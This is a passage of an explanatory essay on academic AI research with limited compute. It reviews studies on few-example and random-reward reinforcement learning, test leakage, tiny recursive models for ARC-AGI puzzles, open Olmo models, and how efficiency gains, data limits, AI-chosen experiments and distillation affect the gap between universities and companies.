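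The grading program looks for a final answer in a marked box, and at first only 60% of the model's MATH500 answers had one. The model also often repeated itself until it reached its length limit. To measure how much of the improvement came from fixing these problems, Wang and colleagues rewarded the model for any boxed answer, right or wrong. The MATH500 score rose to about 65%, so formatting could account for roughly 80% of the gain.

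They reply that training for correct answers added another seven points on MATH500 and about six on average across six tests. Formatting explains a similar share of the improvement from the full dataset. The extra points suggest that the model did learn to use its mathematical ability better, but by much less than the jump from 36% to 73% implies.

A later paper, *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026), reports that a single well-chosen mathematics problem can also improve scores in physics, chemistry and biology. One mathematics problem contains almost no chemistry, so the model must have learned its chemistry in pretraining.

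### Gains from wrong and random rewards

Two months after the one-example paper, a team that included its first author published a more troubling result. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that carried little or no information about which answers were correct. The table shows how much each kind of training raised the model's MATH500 score.

| What the training rewarded | Gain (points) |
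|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Correct answers to a single problem | 26.0 |
| Incorrect answers | 24.1 |
| Answers chosen at random | 21.4 |
| Any boxed answer | 13.8 |

A random reward can't teach mathematics, and Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to something Qwen already did. In 65% of its answers, the model wrote Python code and predicted the output without being able to run the code. It was much more accurate in these answers, and training with random rewards raised their share to more than 90%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any training. The same sentence lowered the scores of Llama and OLMo models, which lacked the skill.

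Random rewards might still strengthen a habit because of clipping, a feature of GRPO that limits how much one update can change the model. The effects of random rewards cancel out on average without clipping, but clipping tends to make them favour whatever the model already does often. When the team turned clipping off, some runs improved and others got worse, apparently by chance.

The team then tested the one-example method on other model families and often found no improvement. Wang and colleagues had already seen a much smaller effect on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, whose average score rose from 17.5% to 19.0%. Training that model on all 1,209 problems raised its average only to 19.8%.

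#### Leaked test questions

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) offered another explanation, that Qwen's pretraining data had included the test problems. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, and it completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases. Llama3.1-8B did so in 3.8%. On a test published after Qwen2.5, neither model completed any problem word for word.

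They then generated new arithmetic problems that could not have been in the training data. Correct rewards steadily improved the model on these problems, while random rewards gave no reliable gain and reversed rewards made it worse. They concluded that the gains on MATH500 came mainly from recalling memorised answers.

The same concern applies to s1 and LIMO. In Wu and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of each problem and could complete the rest for six of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, but for none from AIME 2025. Muennighoff and colleagues filtered their own examples for overlap with the tests, but had no control over Alibaba's pretraining data. Still, leaked problems would also have helped the model before its extra training, so they explain the rise from 8 correct answers to 17 only if that training made memorised solutions easier to recall.

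In the one-example experiment, training on the sail problem raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score from 6.7% to 15.4% on AIME 2024, but only from 4.6% to 7.1% on AIME 2025. The two contests have the same format, so the smaller gain on the newer one could mean that part of the improvement on AIME 2024 came from leaked problems. Each contest has only 30 problems, so the difference could also be due to chance.

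Some researchers doubt that leaked questions are the main explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that random rewards can help even without leaks, and notes that its training datasets are not among the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math. Their absence from the list is weaker evidence than a completion test, because the list may not mention every copy of a problem on the web. The review *Checking the Checkers* (October 2026) considers the question still open because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping settings.

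*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses this effect to find out what versions of OLMo-2, an open model, can already do. It trains each version with random rewards. Because these rewards contain no information about correctness, any lasting improvement must come from the model's existing abilities and the prompt.

Under all these explanations, the models had most of the ability before they were given the few examples. The dispute is also a good example of useful research on a modest budget. Teams based mainly at universities tested a popular claim on small open-weight models and found serious problems with it within about three months, without needing a record score.

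These scores are no longer competitive. Stanford HAI reports that by the end of 2025 the best models had reached or approached the human standard on both AIME and GPQA Diamond. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is far beyond the level of a school competition like AIME.

### Tiny networks for grid puzzles

Small networks trained from scratch don't depend on pretraining that a company paid for. ARC-AGI is a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles are meant to be hard for systems that rely on patterns from huge datasets.

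The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), from June 2025, has 27 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as s1. It scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the test, according to *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026). *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, October 2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which has 7 million parameters and two layers. TRM scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

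#### How the recursion works

TRM uses the same small network again and again to improve its answer. It keeps three things in memory: the puzzle x, its current answer y, and a set of working notes z, all in the form of numbers. The network f then goes through these steps:

1. It updates the notes several times, using the puzzle, the current answer and the previous notes: z ← f(z, y + x).
2. It updates the answer using the new notes: y ← f(y, z).
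3. It repeats both steps, which gives it a chance to correct earlier mistakes.

HRM uses separate networks for the notes and the answer, while TRM uses a single network for both. During training, the program compares the answer with the correct one after each of up to 16 rounds of improvement, so the network learns to improve poor answers as well as produce good ones. Researchers call this deep supervision.

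Reusing a network saves parameters but not operations. *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026) lists settings in which each round has three cycles, each with four updates to the notes and one to the answer, so sixteen rounds use the network 240 times. On a grid of 30 by 30 cells, that takes about 3 × 10¹² FLOP, as much as a 32-billion-parameter language model uses to write about 50 tokens. Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens on a hard problem, so TRM still uses much less compute.

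#### What the score depends on

ARC-AGI-1 has only 400 training puzzles and 400 evaluation puzzles, according to *Selection, Reflection and Self-Refinement* (2025). Developers augment these by rotating or reflecting the grids or swapping their colours, which usually leaves the rule unchanged. This adds useful human knowledge about which changes do not matter. Training also repeats the data for 100,000 epochs in the settings above. HRM and TRM are therefore sample-efficient in the same way as the slowrun's ensembles, making many passes over few distinct examples.

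The ARC Prize team, which runs the benchmark, reported in an August 2025 blog post, *The hidden drivers of HRM's performance on ARC-AGI*, that HRM's two-network design added little to its score over an ordinary transformer of similar size. Repeatedly refining the answer mattered much more, especially during training, and so did augmentation. TRM fits this finding, since it dropped the second network and scored higher.

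The analysis also found that most of the score came from training on the example pairs from the test puzzles themselves. The rules allow this because the final answers stay hidden. But HRM learns each puzzle's rule during training, so unlike a person or a language model, it can't attempt a new puzzle without first training on its examples. Its developers also released separate versions for Sudoku and mazes. A high score here is evidence that HRM learns narrow puzzles efficiently, but only weak evidence of general reasoning.

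Jolicoeur-Martineau reports that when TRM came out in late 2025, it scored higher on ARC-AGI than DeepSeek R1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with less than 0.01% of their parameters. Companies have since replaced all three models, so this result is weak evidence of how TRM compares with the models of late 2026. The three language models could also write code, translate and answer questions about history, which TRM can't do.

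Jolicoeur-Martineau works at a Samsung laboratory in Montréal, so TRM is an example of a small model doing well, but not of a university beating a company. The TRM paper won first place among the papers in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), and others quickly built on it. One later network has 2 million parameters, and *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) cites more than a dozen related papers. Researchers can change and retrain a 7-million-parameter network without needing anything from a company, which may matter more for academic research than TRM's leaderboard rank.

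### Olmo, an open model from a non-profit

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, trains fully open general language models. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, along with the training data, code, logs and intermediate versions. They describe Olmo 3.1 Think 32B as the strongest fully open reasoning model so far.

Stanford HAI finds the model comparable to xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks, with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. This is a broader achievement than solving grid puzzles, because the model handles mathematics, code and general questions. But Grok 4 may be much better on other tests, and a model's size is a poor guide to what it cost to train.

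If Ai2 trained this model on 3 trillion tokens, as many as the much smaller OLMo-1B, one pass would take roughly 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP by the 6 × N × D rule. That is about 1/900 of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Four A100s running at 40% of their rated speed would need about 37 years. Later training stages and failed experiments would add to this.

Almost no university could do this on its own machines, but a national facility could. At the H100 speed assumed earlier, it would take about four days on all 5,448 of Isambard-AI's chips. A group would have to persuade the facility to pause all other work for those four days, or use a tenth of the machine for more than a month.

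Most academics can gain more from Ai2's model by studying it than by trying to match it. Shao and colleagues included earlier OLMo models in their tests partly because anyone can examine the models' training data. Researchers can search that data for benchmark questions, whereas they had to infer leaks in Qwen's from how it completed half-finished questions. Ai2 has also released versions of Olmo 3 that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, so a group with eight GPUs could repeat the one-example experiment and check what was in the model's pretraining data.

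## Whether better efficiency narrows the gap

A method that lets a university train a model with a tenth of the compute does the same for a company, which can use the saved compute to train a larger model. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes who gains from such a method. Much of its theoretical model comes from a 2020 paper on data efficiency, so the model applies directly to the MineRL organisers' proposal.

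### The access effect and the performance effect

In the model, a developer invests i dollars, which buy an amount of compute b. That compute produces an AI system with performance p:

b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b)

Cheaper chips provide more compute per dollar, and better algorithms achieve more performance with the same compute. Either improvement has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that all developers, including those with the largest budgets, can achieve more with the same budget.

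Suppose an ability such as writing working code appears once performance passes a certain level. As efficiency improves, the developer with the most compute reaches that level first, then a smaller company, and eventually a university group. By then the largest developer has moved on to something else.

Better efficiency can greatly increase access. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Better algorithms alone halved the compute needed for this task every nine months between 2012 and 2022.

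Estimates for more recent systems are higher. Ho and colleagues placed many benchmarks on a single scale to compare models that had no benchmarks in common. They estimated that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about six each year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an earlier estimate of three, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six.

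Consider a university that can spend 10²¹ FLOP on a training run, which four A100s could perform in a little over three weeks at 40% of their rated speed. A laboratory can spend 10²⁶, and some task needs a model that takes 10²³ to train today. The university needs a 100-fold gain in efficiency. At sixfold a year, that takes

log(100) / log(6) ≈ 2.6 years

The same gain lets the laboratory do what would take 10²⁸ FLOP today, so it still has 100,000 times the university's compute. But the university's delay depends on the rate of progress.

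| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until the university can do the task | Years until it matches the laboratory's present model |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6.6 | 16.6 |
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 10.5 |
| 6-fold | 2.6 | 6.4 |

Faster progress therefore shortens the university's lag behind the largest laboratory, even though the ratio of their compute stays the same. This matters for research because some abilities appear only above a certain scale. For instance, BabyLM's models could not reliably learn from examples in a prompt. A group studying how training produces that ability needs to reach the scale where it appears, whatever scale the largest laboratory has reached by then.

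The example assumes that the laboratory's compute stays fixed, which is unrealistic. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's compute spending is tripling each year. If the laboratory's training compute grew fivefold a year, the recent rate at the frontier, it would have about 6 million times the university's compute after 2.6 years. The university would then need about 1.9 years to match each further year of the laboratory's progress.

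### Diminishing returns

A huge compute advantage matters less if extra compute brings diminishing returns. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue that models trained on small budgets will approach the performance of the best models, even if some companies keep increasing their compute exponentially faster than everyone else.

The loss formula that Qin and colleagues fitted shows how this could happen. The loss it predicts never falls below 1.35. The table applies their constants to the university and the laboratory, assuming each splits its compute optimally between model size and amount of text. It counts a sixfold gain in efficiency as six times the compute.

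| | University's loss | Laboratory's loss | Largest lead that any laboratory could have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 2.12 | 1.46 | 0.77 |
| After 2.6 years | 1.70 | 1.40 | 0.35 |
| After 6.4 years | 1.46 | 1.36 | 0.11 |

The last column is the university's loss minus 1.35, the limit that no laboratory can get below, however much it spends. The laboratory's actual lead falls from about 0.7 to 0.1. At first, its model typically gives the correct next token nearly twice the probability that the university's model does, but by the end only about 10% more. The exact values are illustrative because Qin and colleagues fitted the formula to models far smaller than the laboratory's, but the lead shrinks under any formula of this kind.

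A small difference in loss may still accompany a large difference in ability. Gundlach and colleagues use benchmark data to argue that loss tracks important capabilities, but their model covers only next-token prediction. Figures that Kaplan published in December 2026 suggest that the link has weakened. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost identical pretraining losses but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than all three but scored only 137.

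Kaplan attributes this to large-scale reinforcement learning, which greatly improved the models' abilities without much change in their pretraining loss. A university could therefore catch up in pretraining and still be far behind after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning may also have diminishing returns, but we can't tell from the loss formula.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) extends the argument to inference compute. It notes that the gains from inference compute usually shrink as more is added, and cites sharply diminishing returns on METR's time horizon, a measure of how long a task an AI system can complete. The pattern is less clear in AISI's cybersecurity results, where a 20-fold increase in the token limit let the best models complete tasks seven times as long.

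The paper also covers the case where a developer uses its growing inference budget to do more tasks, with the same compute for each. Diminishing returns on a single task would not limit that developer in the same way. A company with 1,000 times a university's inference budget could attempt 1,000 times as many research problems, even if its answers to each were no better.

Performance on some tasks also has a ceiling. Pilz and colleagues point out that programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a larger budget now hardly improves accuracy. But they add that a tiny lead can matter a lot where only relative performance counts, such as in high-speed trading. Benchmark records also depend only on relative performance, so diminishing returns could make a university's model nearly as useful as a company's while the company still holds every record.

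### Gains that depend on scale

The worked example gives the university and the laboratory the same sixfold gain, but a new algorithm may help large training runs much more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that developers using the most compute have seen total efficiency gains of tens of thousands of times, while developers of small models have seen gains closer to those from better hardware.

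Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with made-up numbers. Switching to a mixture-of-experts model might cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. The larger run starts with 100,000 times the compute of the smaller one. After both developers switch, the larger run has the equivalent of about 364,000 times as much.

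*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case. Let C be an AI system's capability, T its training compute and A the quality of the available algorithms. The usual assumption is C = A × T, so a better algorithm helps everyone in proportion. The extreme case is

C = min(A, T) × T

Suppose A is 1,000, the university's T is 10 and the laboratory's is 1 million. The university's capability is 10 × 10 = 100, and the laboratory's is 1,000 × 1 million = 1 billion. If A doubles, the laboratory's capability doubles but the university's stays at 100, because the university already lacks the compute to make full use of its algorithms.

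Researchers disagree about how common such gains are. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) tested whether newer methods had changed how steeply loss falls with model size and data, and found a negligible effect. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reached the opposite conclusion, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats that finding as conclusive.

More recently, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the gains at a scale that a university can afford. They took the best-known open training recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on different combinations. With 10¹⁹ FLOP (about 22 hours on one A100), newer text collections improved efficiency 12-fold and newer recipes 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a total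 of about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

At 1.9-fold a year, the university would wait more than seven years for its 100-fold gain, instead of 2.6. That may be too pessimistic, because Patel and Han tested only pretraining, with published methods and fairly easy questions. Estimates from the benchmark scores of finished models can also reflect better post-training. Still, the sixfold figure is probably too high for a small group that trains its own models from scratch.

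Patel and Han think new model designs contributed mainly by making very large training runs possible, for instance by keeping them stable. Better text may instead help small models more. A small model can store only so much, so it benefits from carefully chosen text, while a large one can learn from a bigger and messier collection. Research on choosing data might therefore help universities more than companies.

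The bias towards large scale may also be partly a choice. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that researchers may have developed algorithms for large runs because companies were expanding their compute. If so, people who focused on small runs might find gains the field has overlooked. Contests such as BabyLM already encourage such work, although several methods that did well there use a lot of compute for their size.

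### When text is the limit

A shortage of text would affect the laboratory long before the university. Under Chinchilla's rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, the university's 10²¹ FLOP would optimally train a model with 2.9 billion parameters on 58 billion tokens, and the laboratory's 10²⁶ FLOP would train one with 910 billion parameters on about 18 trillion tokens. Public text collections already hold far more than 58 billion tokens, so the university would run out of compute before it ran out of text.

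The amount of text the laboratory needs grows with the square root of its compute. If its compute grows fivefold a year, it needs about 2.2 times as much text each year, but the text on the web grows by only about 3% a year. Once the laboratory runs short of text, more compute helps it less, and the university can catch up a little.

A method that learns more from the same text, such as ensembles with their estimated 5.17-fold data saving, would remove that obstacle for a laboratory that had used up the web. The university would have no reason to use ensembles on ordinary web text, because they take extra compute and it has plenty of text left. In this case, sample-efficient learning would widen the gap.

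The university would benefit more where nobody has much data, such as when studying a language with few written sources or working with a single robot arm. Having 100,000 times the compute doesn't give a company more recordings of a rare language. But Pilz and colleagues warn that one developer could end up with much of the high-quality data in a field, and methods that save compute would then help its rivals less.

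### Finding a better method

In the December article that includes the loss figures, Kaplan also says that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in models' capabilities in recent years. Yet he calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true if researchers need a lot of compute to find better algorithms.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that AI laboratories spend most of their compute on experiments. Even the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI, which have far less compute than Anthropic and can copy some of its methods, spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs.

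Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple equation for the relationship:

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Under this equation, a university group with as many researchers as a company team but a thousandth of the research compute would progress at about 1/22 of the company team's rate, and would need 285 times as many researchers to keep up. The exponents are rough assumptions about work at a frontier laboratory, and nobody has tested them across such a large difference in compute. If they are even roughly right, the university group would be much slower but make far more progress per GPU-hour.

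The equation leaves out how hard it is to recognise a method that works only at scale. In Davidson's example, a university that compared the two designs at 10²⁰ FLOP would see a 1.1-fold saving, which variation between runs could easily hide. It would need 10²⁵ FLOP, or more than 600 years on four A100s, to see the fourfold saving directly.

A careful group could still find signs of it. If the saving grows by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in compute, the new design would do worse than the old one at 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ FLOP, with a "saving" of about 0.66 and 0.85, before pulling ahead at 10²⁰. This steady improvement would suggest that the method would do well in larger runs. Training three models with each design at all three sizes would take four A100s about 15 days. The group would then need someone with a larger cluster to check the prediction, and a referee might not be impressed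 by a method that loses two comparisons out of three.

#### AI that chooses experiments

Researchers can also save compute by choosing better experiments, and AI can now help with this. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) describes a benchmark of eight open-ended AI research problems. The AI model under test designs an experiment, a separate coding agent carries it out, and the model uses the results to decide what to try next. The model stops after 40 H100-hours or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever comes first. Every model uses the same coding agent, so differences in programming skill don't affect the comparison.

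Twenty-four human experts attempted the problems, and the best human attempt on each was the baseline. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as that baseline, and its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the average human run. With that efficiency, it could match a result that took an expert 40 H100-hours in about 17. The 95% confidence interval for the efficiency ratio runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the advantage could be small.

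A university could afford to use AI this way. Forty H100-hours is ten hours on four H100s, and Opus 5.5 costs much less than an expert. The saving may be smaller for a group that relies on PhD students, who probably cost less than the experts did. Some groups would have trouble paying for Opus 5.5 if their grants cover equipment but not access to a company's model.

Companies can use the same AI with far larger budgets, and they also have newer, unreleased models. Sherburn found that the best models' efficiency with compute had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that continued, a company with a private model three months ahead of the public ones would get twice as much from each experiment. But the models' final scores on the problems doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of recent acceleration, so a three-month lead may be worth much less.

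### How methods spread

An efficient method helps universities only if they learn about it. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI published the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. They conclude that new methods now spread mainly when employees change companies, when information leaks or when someone else has the same idea.

Companies still have strong reasons for secrecy. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had most of its strongest evidence removed before publication. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". According to IT之家, Anthropic also believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors. If that's true, some of its methods haven't reached even other large companies, which can afford to hire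 away its staff.

Outsiders can often work out a method once they know it is possible. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, some using several times less compute.

Epoch AI doubts that copying closes the gap, because large companies also copy from academics. They read academic papers and can adopt a published method at once, as the developers of two very large Chinese models did with Muon. They also hire academics, who bring their knowledge with them. By the time a smaller developer has copied a method and trained a new model, the company it copied from will have made further progress.

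Distillation more clearly favours developers with less compute. A small developer can train its model on a stronger model's answers, as the s1 team did with Gemini's, without paying to develop the stronger model. Epoch AI estimates that this could cut the compute needed by several times, though probably by less than tenfold across a broad range of abilities. About 4 billion tokens of answers can be enough. By the 6 × N × D rule, training a 7-billion-parameter model on that many would take four A100s about four days.

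Models trained on a larger model's answers perform worse the smaller they are. DeepSeek's R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, while two smaller models that DeepSeek trained on its answers scored 49.1% with 7 billion parameters and 33.8% with 1.5 billion. The gap was smaller in mathematics, where the 7-billion-parameter model scored 92.8% on the MATH benchmark against R1's 97.3%. A university can therefore get a small model that is strong in one subject, provided that companies don't decide to keep their best models for themselves or for selected customers.

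### Companies that want to learn from less data

Universities are no longer the only ones working on sample-efficient learning. Flapping Airplanes, a start-up, raised $180 million in January 2026 to develop AI that learns from far less data. It had 11 people and was two months old, according to TBPN Digest's *Flapping Airplanes raises $180M at $1.5B valuation to train human-level AI* (2026). The company estimates that people are 100,000 to 1 million times more data-efficient than current models. The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* reports that it is considering replacements for gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a network's parameters. Another start-up with similar aims, Core Automation, was seeking up to $1 billion.

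At the 2024 price of about $250,000 for a machine with eight H100s, Flapping Airplanes' $180 million would buy 5,760 GPUs, slightly more than Isambard-AI has. The company will have to spend much of the money on other things, but it could still give each of its researchers far more compute than a typical academic has. But the whole sum is less than 0.5% of what Anthropic now spends on compute in a year. Flapping Airplanes' investors evidently think a small team can find something important about learning without a frontier lab's budget, which is encouraging for universities too.

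The company wants data efficiency largely because it hopes to adapt AI to businesses that have only small amounts of data, rather than to make training cheaper. It has put off looking for customers to concentrate on research. Aidan Smith, one of its founders, suspects that data-efficient models may be no cheaper to run and could even be larger than today's, and he cites the human brain as a precedent. If Smith is right, a university might easily collect enough data to train such a model but lack the GPUs to run it.
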